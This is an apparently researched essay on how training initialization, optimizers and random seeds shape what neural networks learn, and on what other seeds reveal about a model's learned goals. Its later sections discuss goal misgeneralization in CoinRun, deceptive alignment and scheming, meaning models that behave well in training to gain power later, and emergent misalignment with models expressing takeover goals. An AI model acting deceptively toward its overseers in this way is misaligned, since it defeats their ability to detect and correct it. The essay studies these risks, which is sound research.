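When α is large, Q behaves like the sum of the squared coefficients, and training selects the same solution as ordinary regression started from zero. When α is small, Q behaves like the sum of their absolute values, which favors solutions with many zero coefficients.

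Take the input (1, 2) with the desired output 5. The smallest sum of squares is at β = (1, 2), and the smallest sum of absolute values is at (0, 2.5). The theorem also covers unequal starting weights, provided that pᵢ and qᵢ start equal for each input and none is zero. In the last column of this table, the weights on the first input start at 2α instead of α:

| α | β from equal starting weights | β when the first input's weights start twice as large |
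|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | (2.50, 1.25) |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | (2.44, 1.28) |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | (0.59, 2.20) |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | (0.06, 2.47) |

These two starts lead to quite different functions when the starting weights are large, but to nearly the same function when the weights are small. So although starting weights are random in practice, their relative sizes hardly affect the outcome at a small scale.

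A network that starts with large weights needs to change them only slightly to fit the data, so it stays near its starting point and behaves like its linear approximation there, as in fine-tuning. Small starting weights have to grow a lot. Each grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to how strongly the data pulls on it, so the weights with the strongest pull on them end up many times larger than the others, regardless of which started larger.

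It isn't clear how much real networks benefit from this. In networks with two layers, the small-scale limit can require an exponentially small α, and training from such small weights is slow. In experiments with nonlinear networks, Woodworth and colleagues found that standard initializations lie near the edge of the large-weight regime. Small starting weights also don't guarantee agreement in classification. In the cubed network, (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2) still have different winners when both are scaled down by the same factor.

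With finite steps, the order of the data can affect which solution a run reaches. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) replaces gradient flow with ordinary gradient descent, with and without random batches. If all layers start with the same weights and the steps are small enough, the limit solves the same kind of problem as under gradient flow, but with an adjusted starting point. The adjustment depends on the step sizes and on every point the run passed through, and it vanishes as the step sizes approach zero. Unlike in ordinary linear regression, two runs with the same initialization can therefore reach slightly different solutions if they see the batches in different orders, even though both fit the data exactly.

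### Adam prefers something else, for a while

Most large networks are trained with Adam or a variant of it rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's update by the size of that weight's recent gradients. On a single example, the gradients of all the weights rise and fall together, so this division makes every weight move by the same amount (ignoring the small constant ε that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero).

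For the input (1, 2) with the desired output 5, linear regression trained by ordinary gradient descent from zero weights ends at the weights (1, 2), whereas Adam ends at (1.67, 1.67). Adam's solution has the smallest maximum weight of any that fit, consistent with the observation in *Blockwise Adaptivity* (2019) that adaptive methods reach solutions with a low maximum weight. The seed still matters with Adam, because w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value during training, so different random starts generally lead to different solutions.

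Earlier theorems on separable linear classification showed that Adam without ε approaches the separator with the largest margin relative to its largest weight, but that with any positive ε it eventually approaches the same separator as gradient descent. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that one run can come close to both, at very different times. While the gradients are much larger than ε, Adam moves all weights at roughly the same speed. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, it behaves like gradient descent, but by then the weights are large and their direction changes very slowly.

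Suppose the step size falls as t^(−a), with a between ⅓ and 1. The time until Adam behaves like gradient descent grows like

(ln(1/ε))^(1/(1 − a)),

while the time until the classifier gets appreciably closer to the gradient-descent separator grows like a power of 1/ε. With ε = 10⁻⁸, a common default, and a = ½, the expression comes to about 340. If we set the unknown constant in the other exponent to 1, the second time is about 10¹⁶. These are not predictions for any real run, but they show that the solution Adam approaches in infinite time may be irrelevant to the model that people actually use. Fan and Szepesvári assume a linear model, a sufficiently small ε and steps that use the whole dataset.

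*Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) found that Adam can converge to a different classifier when it processes the examples in batches than when it processes them all at once. This doesn't show that seeds that shuffle the data differently lead to different classifiers, but it means we can't assume that the finding that gradient descent's result doesn't depend on data order also holds for Adam. For AdaGrad, an older adaptive method, Gunasekar and colleagues showed that the direction the weights converge to can depend on the initial conditions and the step size, even for a linear classifier on separable data.

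Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the margin results to smooth homogeneous networks trained with Adam without ε, or with Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts whole weight matrices. They assume that the learning rate decays and that the direction of the parameters converges to one that classifies every training example correctly. This direction then meets the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin, with the parameters' size measured differently for each optimizer. As with Lyu and Li's theorem, several solutions can meet these conditions.

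### How much of this applies to transformers?

Researchers have proved similar results for simplified transformers. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) uses a model whose output is linear in its trained weights, so the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies directly and the weights converge to the same direction from every start. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) proves that, under some technical assumptions, a minimal attention model trained on a copying task approaches a maximum-margin solution, with attention increasingly concentrated on the correct match. *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) derives a margin result for a simplified transformer whose prediction matrix stays fixed while the attention weights train.

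*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) finds that training pushes attention toward a few positions, even if many spread-out attention patterns would give the same predictions. Runs from different seeds could therefore concentrate their attention to a similar degree, while the positions they attend to still depend on initialization.

A bigger problem for applying margin theorems to language models is that text isn't separable. Text has entropy, so the loss can't approach zero, and the model shouldn't become ever more confident. Suppose the input (1, 1) appears four times, three times with the label +1 and once with −1. Logistic loss is lowest when the model gives +1 a probability of 75%, so w₁ + w₂ converges to ln 3 ≈ 1.1, while w₁ − w₂ again keeps its starting value. At (1, −1), our two starts lead to probabilities of 60% and 35% for +1. Classification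 with uncertain labels is therefore more like regression, where part of the start survives, than like separable classification.

Language models usually train with weight decay, which could remove such remnants. According to a result by Xie and Li (2024), cited by Gronich and Vardi, if a run with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) converges, it ends at a point that meets the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss under a limit on the largest weight. But in a deep network, many points can meet these conditions, and a language model may stop training long before it reaches one.

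### Three outcomes from almost the same model

The cubed network has two simpler relatives. If we write f(x) = u₁^L x₁ + u₂^L x₂ and train on the input (1, 1) with the label +1, then L = 1 is the linear classifier from before. Changing only L changes what runs from different seeds converge to. In this table both weights start positive, and the functions leave out their overall size:

| L | What stays constant in training | Limit from (0.2, 0.1) | Limits from all positive starts |
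|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u₁ − u₂ | 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | one function |
| 2 | u₁/u₂ | 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂ | every mixture of x₁ and x₂ |
| 3 | 1/u₁ − 1/u₂ | x₁ | x₁ or x₂, except after an exact tie |

With L = 2, all the mixtures have the same margin, and the starting ratio determines which one a run reaches. Weight decay doesn't change this, because it shrinks both weights by the same proportion and so preserves their ratio.

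The margin theorem can hold whether gradient descent prefers one function, a few separate ones, or a continuous family in which every seed gives a different result. To conclude that seeds agree, we would also need to know that all solutions to the margin problem compute the same function and that training lasts long enough to get close to one. Nobody has shown this for a realistic deep network. The theorems also measure simplicity by the size of the parameters, so they don't settle whether a preference for functions that are simple as a whole would make the outcome more predictable.

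## Can the outcome be predicted without following the course of training?

With the minimum-norm and maximum-margin theorems, one can predict the result of training a simple model without following the training itself. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, ask whether the same is possible for large networks. They describe two extremes of path dependence, which is how sensitive a model's behavior is to the details of training.

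At one extreme, what a network learns early determines the final model. Once the network has a circuit (a group of units that together perform one step of a computation) for part of the task, there is little pressure to learn another for that part, so the first circuit survives to the end of training. Different runs learn different circuits first. Predicting the final model would therefore require working out what the network learns in the first tenth of training, then what it learns next given those circuits, and so on.

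At the other extreme, the order of learning doesn't matter. Training often replaces clumsy early circuits with better ones, and the result follows from a fixed preference over finished solutions, such as a preference for the circuit with the fewest connections. One could then tell which of two candidate solutions is more likely without simulating training.

Hebbar and Hubinger raise the question partly because forecasts of whether a model will learn deceptive goals depend on the answer, but they don't take a side.

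### Consistency over time and between runs

Hebbar and Hubinger also distinguish two kinds of consistency. A training recipe is consistent over time if the finished model can be predicted well from a half-trained one, and consistent between runs if it can be predicted well from another finished model trained with slightly different settings. Placing recipes on a single scale from low to high path dependence assumes that more of one kind means less of the other. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether this is true.

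The cubed network f(x) = u₁³x₁ + u₂³x₂ shows that it isn't always. Trained on the input (1, 1), it ends up relying on whichever weight started larger. Trained on (2, 1), it ends up relying on u₁ whenever u₁ starts at more than half of u₂. If all starting weights lie between 0.1 and 0.19, that happens with every seed. Together with two tasks from earlier sections, this gives all four combinations:

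| Example | Does the half-trained model predict the final one? | Does one run predict another? |
|---|---|---|
| Cubed network trained on (1, 1) | yes | no |
| Cubed network trained on (2, 1) | yes | yes |
| Modular addition, when networks memorize the examples long before they learn to add | no | yes, in their answers |
| Forming questions from mixed data, when runs swing between two grammatical rules | no | no |

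### Does training sample from a fixed distribution?

The strongest case for a fixed preference comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, which uses random batches. They compare two probabilities for each function f that fits the training set S. The first, P_SGD(f | S), is the chance that training from a random start ends at f. The second is the chance of getting f by drawing random parameters again and again until they fit S:

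P_B(f | S) = P(f)/P(S).

P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn parameters compute f, and P(S) is the probability that they compute some function that fits S. P_B does not depend on training, so if it matches the probability that training produces f, the architecture and the distribution of starting weights already determine how likely each outcome is.

Their main experiment worked like this:

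1. Choose 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST for training and 100 for testing. The task is to tell odd digits from even ones.
2. Train a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units until it first gets every training image right. Record its 100 test answers as a string of zeros and ones, and treat that string as the function it has learned.
3. Repeat this a million times with new random starts, and count how often each string appears.
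4. Estimate P_B by drawing a million strings from a Gaussian process. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, the outputs of random networks follow a joint bell curve, and a formula adjusts that curve to the training labels.
5. Compare the two sets of frequencies.

Of the 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible strings, the same few tens made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The two samples shared 913 strings, which covered 97.70% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random draws. The frequencies of these shared strings in the two samples typically agreed within a factor of ten. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other optimizers and architectures, on pictures of clothing and on film reviews.

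The match relies on several approximations. Step 4 replaces the real network with an infinitely wide one and treats the labels as numbers to fit by regression. For the more common cross-entropy loss, Mingard and colleagues needed a further approximation, and the frequencies matched less closely. Infinite width alone doesn't guarantee a match. They also tried the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. It missed the strings that about a third of the SGD runs produced, so random sampling imitated real training better than this idealized version of training.

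However, the match is less remarkable than the 10³⁰ possible strings suggest. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent across runs, as Jordan later found on CIFAR-10. The frequency of every string can then be estimated from the error rates of the 100 individual images, most of which are close to zero. For example, if half of all runs misclassify each of two images, a tenth misclassify each of five others, and none misclassify the remaining 93, the average error is 1.5% and 24 strings make up 92% of the probability. Any two methods that are this accurate and tend to misclassify the same few images would match about as well.

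Runs from different seeds can follow a fixed distribution and still disagree. In this invented example, two runs would give identical answers to all 100 images only about 9% of the time, though we know the exact probability of every outcome. If Mingard and colleagues are right, we can predict the spread of outcomes without following training, but not the result of a particular run. Their test images came from the same source as the training data, so the experiment couldn't show whether the match extends to unfamiliar inputs, where the BERT runs differed most.

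### Replacing gradient descent with guessing

For very small training sets, researchers can draw random parameters until some fit the data, instead of using the Gaussian process. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, call this "guess and check". Their volume hypothesis is that, among all the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data take up far more of parameter space than those that do worse. Gradient descent would then find good solutions mainly because they are common.

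The experiments used LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 parameters, each drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. The tasks had two classes and 2 to 32 training images. Guessing is too slow for much larger training sets, because a random labeling fits 16 images once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 images once in about 4.3 billion.

Guess and check reached test accuracy similar to that of SGD only when the networks compared had similar training loss. Chiang and colleagues rescaled the weights before measuring this loss, since larger weights alone can lower it. In slides on the work, they acknowledge that SGD does much better when the losses aren't matched, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

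Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the similarity between SGD and guessing to the scale of the starting weights. They produced 2,000 LeNets with each method, all fitting the same 16 images of zeros and sevens. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, its average test accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for guessing. With the smaller starting weights standard in practice, SGD reached 96.3%. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guessing, because it doesn't change which class a relu network without bias terms picks.

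Large starting weights produce large outputs. As soon as all the answers are right, the loss is tiny and training practically stops. The two-weight linear classifier shows why this makes SGD look like guessing. Draw its weights from a bell curve centered on zero and train it on the input (1, 1) with the label +1. The maximum-margin solution also puts (1, −0.5) in the positive class. These are the shares of runs that do so:

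| How the weights are found | Share that put (1, −0.5) in the positive class |
|---|---|
| Random draws that fit the training example | 60% |
| Gradient descent, stopped as soon as it fits | 55% |
| Gradient descent, continued for a very long time | 100% |

The preference for a large margin develops mostly after the classifier has fitted the data, and Mingard and colleagues stopped most runs at the first epoch without training errors. Stopping early may have helped the match, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the match persisted when they trained with the optimizer AdaGrad for another 64 epochs.

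Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from guessed networks, and this improved test accuracy in almost every case. So with 16 training images, the typical network that fits the data is clearly worse than the one gradient descent finds.

### Does more data close the gap?

The volume hypothesis could still hold for larger training sets. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested it with up to 600 images and ten classes, on networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm from physics instead of guessing weights at random until some fit the data. The algorithm takes a random walk through the possible weight settings, and the more often it has visited an accuracy level, the less likely it is to return there. The penalty each level needs for all levels to be visited equally often shows how many settings that level contains.

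The "random" column in this table gives the most common test accuracy among settings that fit every training image. The figures are for the smallest of three architectures, and the last column is calculated from the accuracies:

| Dataset | Training images | Random | Gradient descent | Gap (points) | Random errors per gradient-descent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
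| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows. It does shrink in percentage points, but a gap between two accuracies has to shrink as both approach 100%. Measured by the ratio of errors, the advantage grew between 30 and 600 images in all three architectures on MNIST and fell in all three on Fashion-MNIST. These comparisons use gradient descent on the full training set; with small batches, the ratio on MNIST rose in two architectures and fell in one. So it's unclear whether the gap would close with realistic amounts of data. Pakman and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues (2026)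 in which typical low-loss networks trained on more data often did as well as SGD or better.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect random networks to do well eventually. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study networks of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn evenly from all settings within fixed limits that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can closely approximate the true function, they prove that the random network's error rate is, with high probability, at most about

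wdWD/n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, so settings that compute nearly the same function take up a lot of room. For a small network with w = 10 and d = 3 inside one with W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, whereas the large network has about 10 million parameters.

But the preference depends on the architecture. *Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) reports that the guess-and-check result holds with a different loss function but not in an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky et al., 2025) proves that in matrix factorization, where the model is a product of several matrices, guessing gets worse with wider matrices and better with more of them. Peleg and Hein had found that greater depth hurt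 guessing in their image classifiers, so there is no simple rule for when gradient descent matters.

Except for the experiment by Mingard and colleagues, these tests compare only accuracies, so even if the accuracy gap closed, that wouldn't prove that training draws from the fixed distribution.

### Different routes to the same place

The case for path dependence starts from the fact that runs can take visibly different routes through training. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) maps these routes using 40 seeds on each of several tasks. It tracks 14 summary statistics, such as the overall size of the weights, and fits a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states and estimates how likely a run is to move from one state to another.

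In modular addition, some runs went straight from the initial state to the final one, while others passed through one or two extra states and converged thousands of epochs later. The share of time a run spent in each state explained 98% of the variance in when it converged. By contrast, all 40 runs of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 followed a single route, and so did 40 smaller networks on MNIST.

The forks came from the architecture and training settings, not the task. When Hu and colleagues removed two standard stabilizing features from the ResNet, batch normalization and the connections that skip layers, its map split into two branches. Runs on the fast branch converged after about 3,500 steps on average, and runs on the slow branch after about 7,300. In modular addition, adding layer normalization and using smaller batches removed the fork and made training about 30 times faster.

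These experiments measured when runs reached a given accuracy, not which function they learned. A run that takes a detour and reaches that accuracy late isn't path dependent in Hebbar and Hubinger's sense if it ends up behaving like the others. The fine-tuned BERT and CLIP models are better evidence of path dependence, because some of those runs had learned different rules by the end of training.

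In *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues compared the endpoints of two routes through training. They trained networks on modular addition, MNIST and recognizing the phases of a simple model of a magnet. On each task, some networks learned steadily, with training and test loss falling together, while others showed grokking, in which a network fits the training data long before it does well on new data. The full paper, *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), describes how the researchers switched between the two by multiplying all the starting weights by a constant, leaving the data, architecture and regularization unchanged.

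Both routes led to the same features. In the magnet task, for example, the networks learned to calculate the magnet's energy. But the route affected how efficiently they encoded these features, by up to a factor of ten. For modular addition, "the same features" presumably means the same family of features, since the particular frequencies vary with the seed anyway.

There is also evidence that ordinary training runs follow a similar course. *Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2020) found that networks trained on common image datasets learn to classify the examples in a similar order, whatever their starting weights. The similarity was strongest between networks with the same architecture, but it also held across architectures. It disappeared on some artificial datasets, so it depends on the data as well as the networks.

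This counts against the idea that runs learn different things first, but the order could still matter. If every run learns the same features first, those features could completely determine the final model and the runs would still agree.

### When every seed agrees but a nudge changes the result

In the comments on Hebbar and Hubinger's post, one person was ready to bet that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, because results replicate so well. Another offered to take the other side, giving the example of a ReLU network with a hidden layer of 500 units, trained on toy data. When the first 100 or so steps included a penalty on the weights' absolute values, the network learned a different boundary between the classes than it did with no penalty, and kept it for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty was removed.

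The cubed network trained on (2, 1) works the same way. With starting weights between 0.1 and 0.19, every seed leads to a function that relies on x₁. If training instead begins on the input (0, 1) with the label +1, and switches to (2, 1) when u₂ reaches 0.4, every seed leads to a function that relies on x₂. This is because the first weight doesn't move before the switch, so it is then less than half of u₂. Both recipes fit the example (2, 1), but at (1, −1) every seed of the first recipe gives the opposite answer to every seed of the second.

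Running more seeds wouldn't reveal this. The commenter argued that even if only one random start in 10¹⁵ led to the second outcome, a simple change early in training could still produce it reliably. A deliberate change can move the network to places that varying the seed within one training recipe practically never reaches.

The first commenter accepted that such nudges probably exist but wouldn't call this path dependence, since the path doesn't matter for the runs the recipe actually produces. That part of the dispute is about what the term means. Seed experiments can measure the sensitivity to chance that the first commenter had in mind, but not sensitivity to changes in the recipe, which matters when two laboratories train similar models with different code.

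The difference can be large in practice. When Bhargava and colleagues tested BERT models on HANS, the training code affected the results more than the seed did. Five runs with the same code would have given a fairly precise estimate of a number that researchers using different code would not have reproduced.

Path dependence may also be stronger when a model influences its own training data. In ordinary pretraining, the model's predictions don't change the text it trains on. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, so an early tendency affects which answers it later produces and gets rewarded for. Another commenter expected this feedback to be the main source of path dependence that matters for safety in future systems. The experiments with random search and with the routes of training all used fixed datasets, so they didn't test the effect of this feedback.

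## What do other seeds tell us about a model's learned goals?

Hebbar and Hubinger asked how path dependent training is, partly because the answer affects what we should expect about a model's goals. In this section, a learned goal is a description of what a model pursues that correctly predicts its behavior in situations training did not cover. Such a description can predict correctly even if nothing inside the network looks like a goal.

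A description of this kind is useful only if it is much shorter than the list of behaviors it predicts. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on 108 agents, networks that learned to move through small mazes toward an object of a particular color and shape. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs that can be made from 24 objects. For each agent, they gave every object a score such that

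probability of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

If A scores 2 points more than B, and B scores 1 more than C, the agent should choose A over B 88% of the time and A over C 95% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training had only rewarded the agents for reaching one object at a time, so it did not require their choices to be this consistent.

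### Equal loss leaves the goal open

Suppose a game always places a coin at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right-hand end take the same steps and collect the same reward. Training responds only to reward, so even longer training won't push an agent from one goal to the other. The same is true of any two goals that lead to the same actions in every training situation.

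The training procedure may still lead to the same goal every time, just as gradient descent from zero weights always finds the smallest solution in linear regression. Researchers can test for this by training several seeds, but agreement alone doesn't show whether the goal is the one they intended.

### Seeds that agree on the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with obstacles and enemies, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent stays competent in a new environment but earns little reward because it pursues a different goal.

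They report that the behavior was consistent across multiple random seeds, but don't say how many. Other researchers got the same result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found the same wrong goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a newly trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that chose at random between three ways of moving right. The agent's small advantage could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

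So the runs converged on the wrong goal, and more seeds would only have made that result more certain. Changing the training data was much more effective. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents pursued it far more often in the tests. In the replication, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

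Even "go to the right-hand end" was ambiguous, since it could have meant heading for the wall there or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The network also has a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward during training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so the two outputs had learned different goals, both of them wrong.

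### One hundred seeds and an ambiguous color

In another of their experiments, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that it had learned to follow color instead of shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this in a simpler maze with 100 agents that differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line while others still chose the gem.

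They attribute this to the agents receiving each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. An agent that relies on the green channel can also find a green line, but one that relies on the red channel may not detect it. When 100 newly trained agents chose between a red line and a green line on a black background, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

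Whether the seeds seem to agree therefore depends on the test. Nearly all of them appear to have learned "go to the yellow object" when tested with a red line, but tests with a green line show that they had learned different ways of recognizing the goal, which the training mazes never distinguished.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving competently. They tested each choice in 1,000 mazes, so this preference was not a sampling error. But they searched for rare traits after seeing the results, so the preference's true frequency is very uncertain. If it is 1 in 512, an experiment with 100 seeds would miss it 82% of the time.

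### Would every seed be deceptive, or only some?

In these mazes, researchers could reveal the wrong goal by moving an object. Deceptive alignment would be harder to detect. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so helps it achieve a different goal later, and it might behave well in tests for the same reason.

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger argues that deceptive alignment is likely whether path dependence is low or high. His arguments for the two cases have very different implications for seeds.

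With low path dependence, similar training runs end at the same kind of model, the simplest one under the training procedure's biases. Hubinger argues that this favors deception, because a deceptive model can have almost any simple long-term goal and work out that it should behave well for now, whereas an aligned model needs one particular goal or a reliable way of referring to it. On this view, the share of seeds that produce deceptive models should be close to 0% or 100%.

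If training is highly path-dependent, a model may first learn a rough version of the intended goal and only later learn that it is in training. If its goal is still wrong at that point, the model behaves well as a means of achieving that goal, so training has little left to correct. This might happen in some runs and not others, so the share of seeds that produce deceptive models could be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

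Other seeds are most informative in the first case. If someone could determine one model's goal, they would know what to expect from the rest, including models from laboratories that had copied the training recipe imperfectly. In the second case, examining the same model earlier in training would be more useful. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* points out that in this case a goal found halfway through training is more likely to survive to the end.

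Some evidence suggests that early goals persist through later training. Brown and Young trained 96 of their agents on one goal object and then on a second. The agents were still attracted to features of the first object, even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the training order could significantly change the agents' final preferences. Brown and Young trained only one agent per sequence, so the seed could explain a difference between any two agents, but chance is unlikely to explain patterns across many sequences.

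The answer may differ between models. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post argued that path dependence probably varies between training processes. The two games fit this view, since CoinRun agents consistently moved right while the maze agents' choice of color channel depended on the seed.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a probability of about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce a "schemer", a model that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. The estimate applies to goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme. It describes his own uncertainty, which could correspond to very different distributions over seeds. If each seed independently had a 25% chance of producing a schemer, ten seeds would include none only 5.6% of the time. If there were instead a 25% chance that every seed produces one, and otherwise none did, ten seeds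 would include none 75% of the time. Even with a perfect detector of schemers, researchers would therefore need to test several seeds in the first case but only one in the second.

### What counting arguments assume

One argument for expecting models to scheme is that there are many ways to be a schemer. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of the argument, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we are much more likely to get an X. For goals, the argument is that a schemer can want almost anything, while a model that isn't a schemer must have one of a much smaller set of harmless goals.

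The strict version treats all goals that fit the training data as equally likely. Runs with different seeds would then learn different goals, almost all of which would lead to scheming. CoinRun is a clear counterexample to this as a general model of training, because many goals fit its training levels but runs with different seeds kept learning the same one.

Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version of the counting argument, in which scheming deserves a substantial probability because many goals would lead to it and we don't know enough about training to rule them all out. This version is consistent with all seeds learning the same deceptive goal and with them learning many different ones.

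In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks massively overfit, fitting their training data but failing on new data. In the experiment by Mingard and colleagues, for example, nearly every possible labeling of the test images was wrong for about half the images, yet most of the trained networks produced one of a few tens of mostly correct labelings. Belrose and Pope also doubt that AIs have fundamental goals separate from their behavior.

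One commenter agreed that the strict version was very weak and thought even the looser version was weak evidence. Another objected that overfitting is rare because researchers worked out how to prevent it, and nobody has yet done the same for scheming. A further response is that the overfitting argument counts functions when it should count parameter settings. If a function's probability depends on how many parameter settings compute it, a few functions can be far more likely than the rest. The same could be true of goals, but then we would need to know which goals take up the most parameter space, and nobody has measured this for a realistic model.

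Belrose and Pope are right that we can't get the probability of a goal by counting the alternatives, but this doesn't make the intended goal likely. In CoinRun, training strongly favored an unintended goal over the many others that fit.

### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

For language models, the most relevant evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o fine-tuned on code with security flaws sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions and expressed goals such as taking over the world. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced this with GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with two seeds each.

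For each seed, they fine-tuned one copy on insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies completed 240 sentences three times, and another language model rated each completion from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). The effect is how much lower the insecure-code copy scored on average. Five models had a statistically significant effect with at least one seed:

| Model | Parameters | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 | Last checkpoint without a significant effect (of 40 steps) |
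|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | 8 with both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | 24 and 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | 28 with seed 200 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | 36 with seed 200 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | 32 with seed 200 |

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only the first two models are consistently susceptible. However, this classification depends partly on the significance threshold. Llama's effect with seed 100 was almost as large as Qwen3-235B's but didn't count because it was not significant. The tests also treat completions, not training runs, as the sample, so they show only that two particular copies differ.

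In the three inconsistent models, the effect didn't appear until step 28 or later. The runs with the other seed may just have been slower, and a few more steps might have made them misaligned too. The experiment can't distinguish slower runs from runs that would have stayed aligned.

The seed also affected when models became less truthful. With seed 100, Llama-3.1-70B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, declined from around step 12, before the model had measurably improved at writing insecure code. With seed 200, the score did not decline significantly up to step 32, when the model had learned 93% of the task. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base showed the reverse, declining early with seed 200 and later with seed 100. Stopping training early would therefore have prevented the decline with only one of the two seeds.

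For Llama, the seed that reduced truthfulness earlier was the one without a significant effect on the sentence completions, so it isn't clear which of the two runs should count as worse. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could have very different patterns of behavior. Two seeds with the same rate might likewise have learned different things.

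### A common direction, or a common starting point?

Other experiments found more agreement. Schreiber and Goldstein, reviewing earlier work, write that Arturi and colleagues (2025) showed that fine-tuning on different harmful tasks changes the parameters within a shared subspace. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts, respectively. All three also shifted toward the misaligned answer in nine of ten answer pairs held out for validation.

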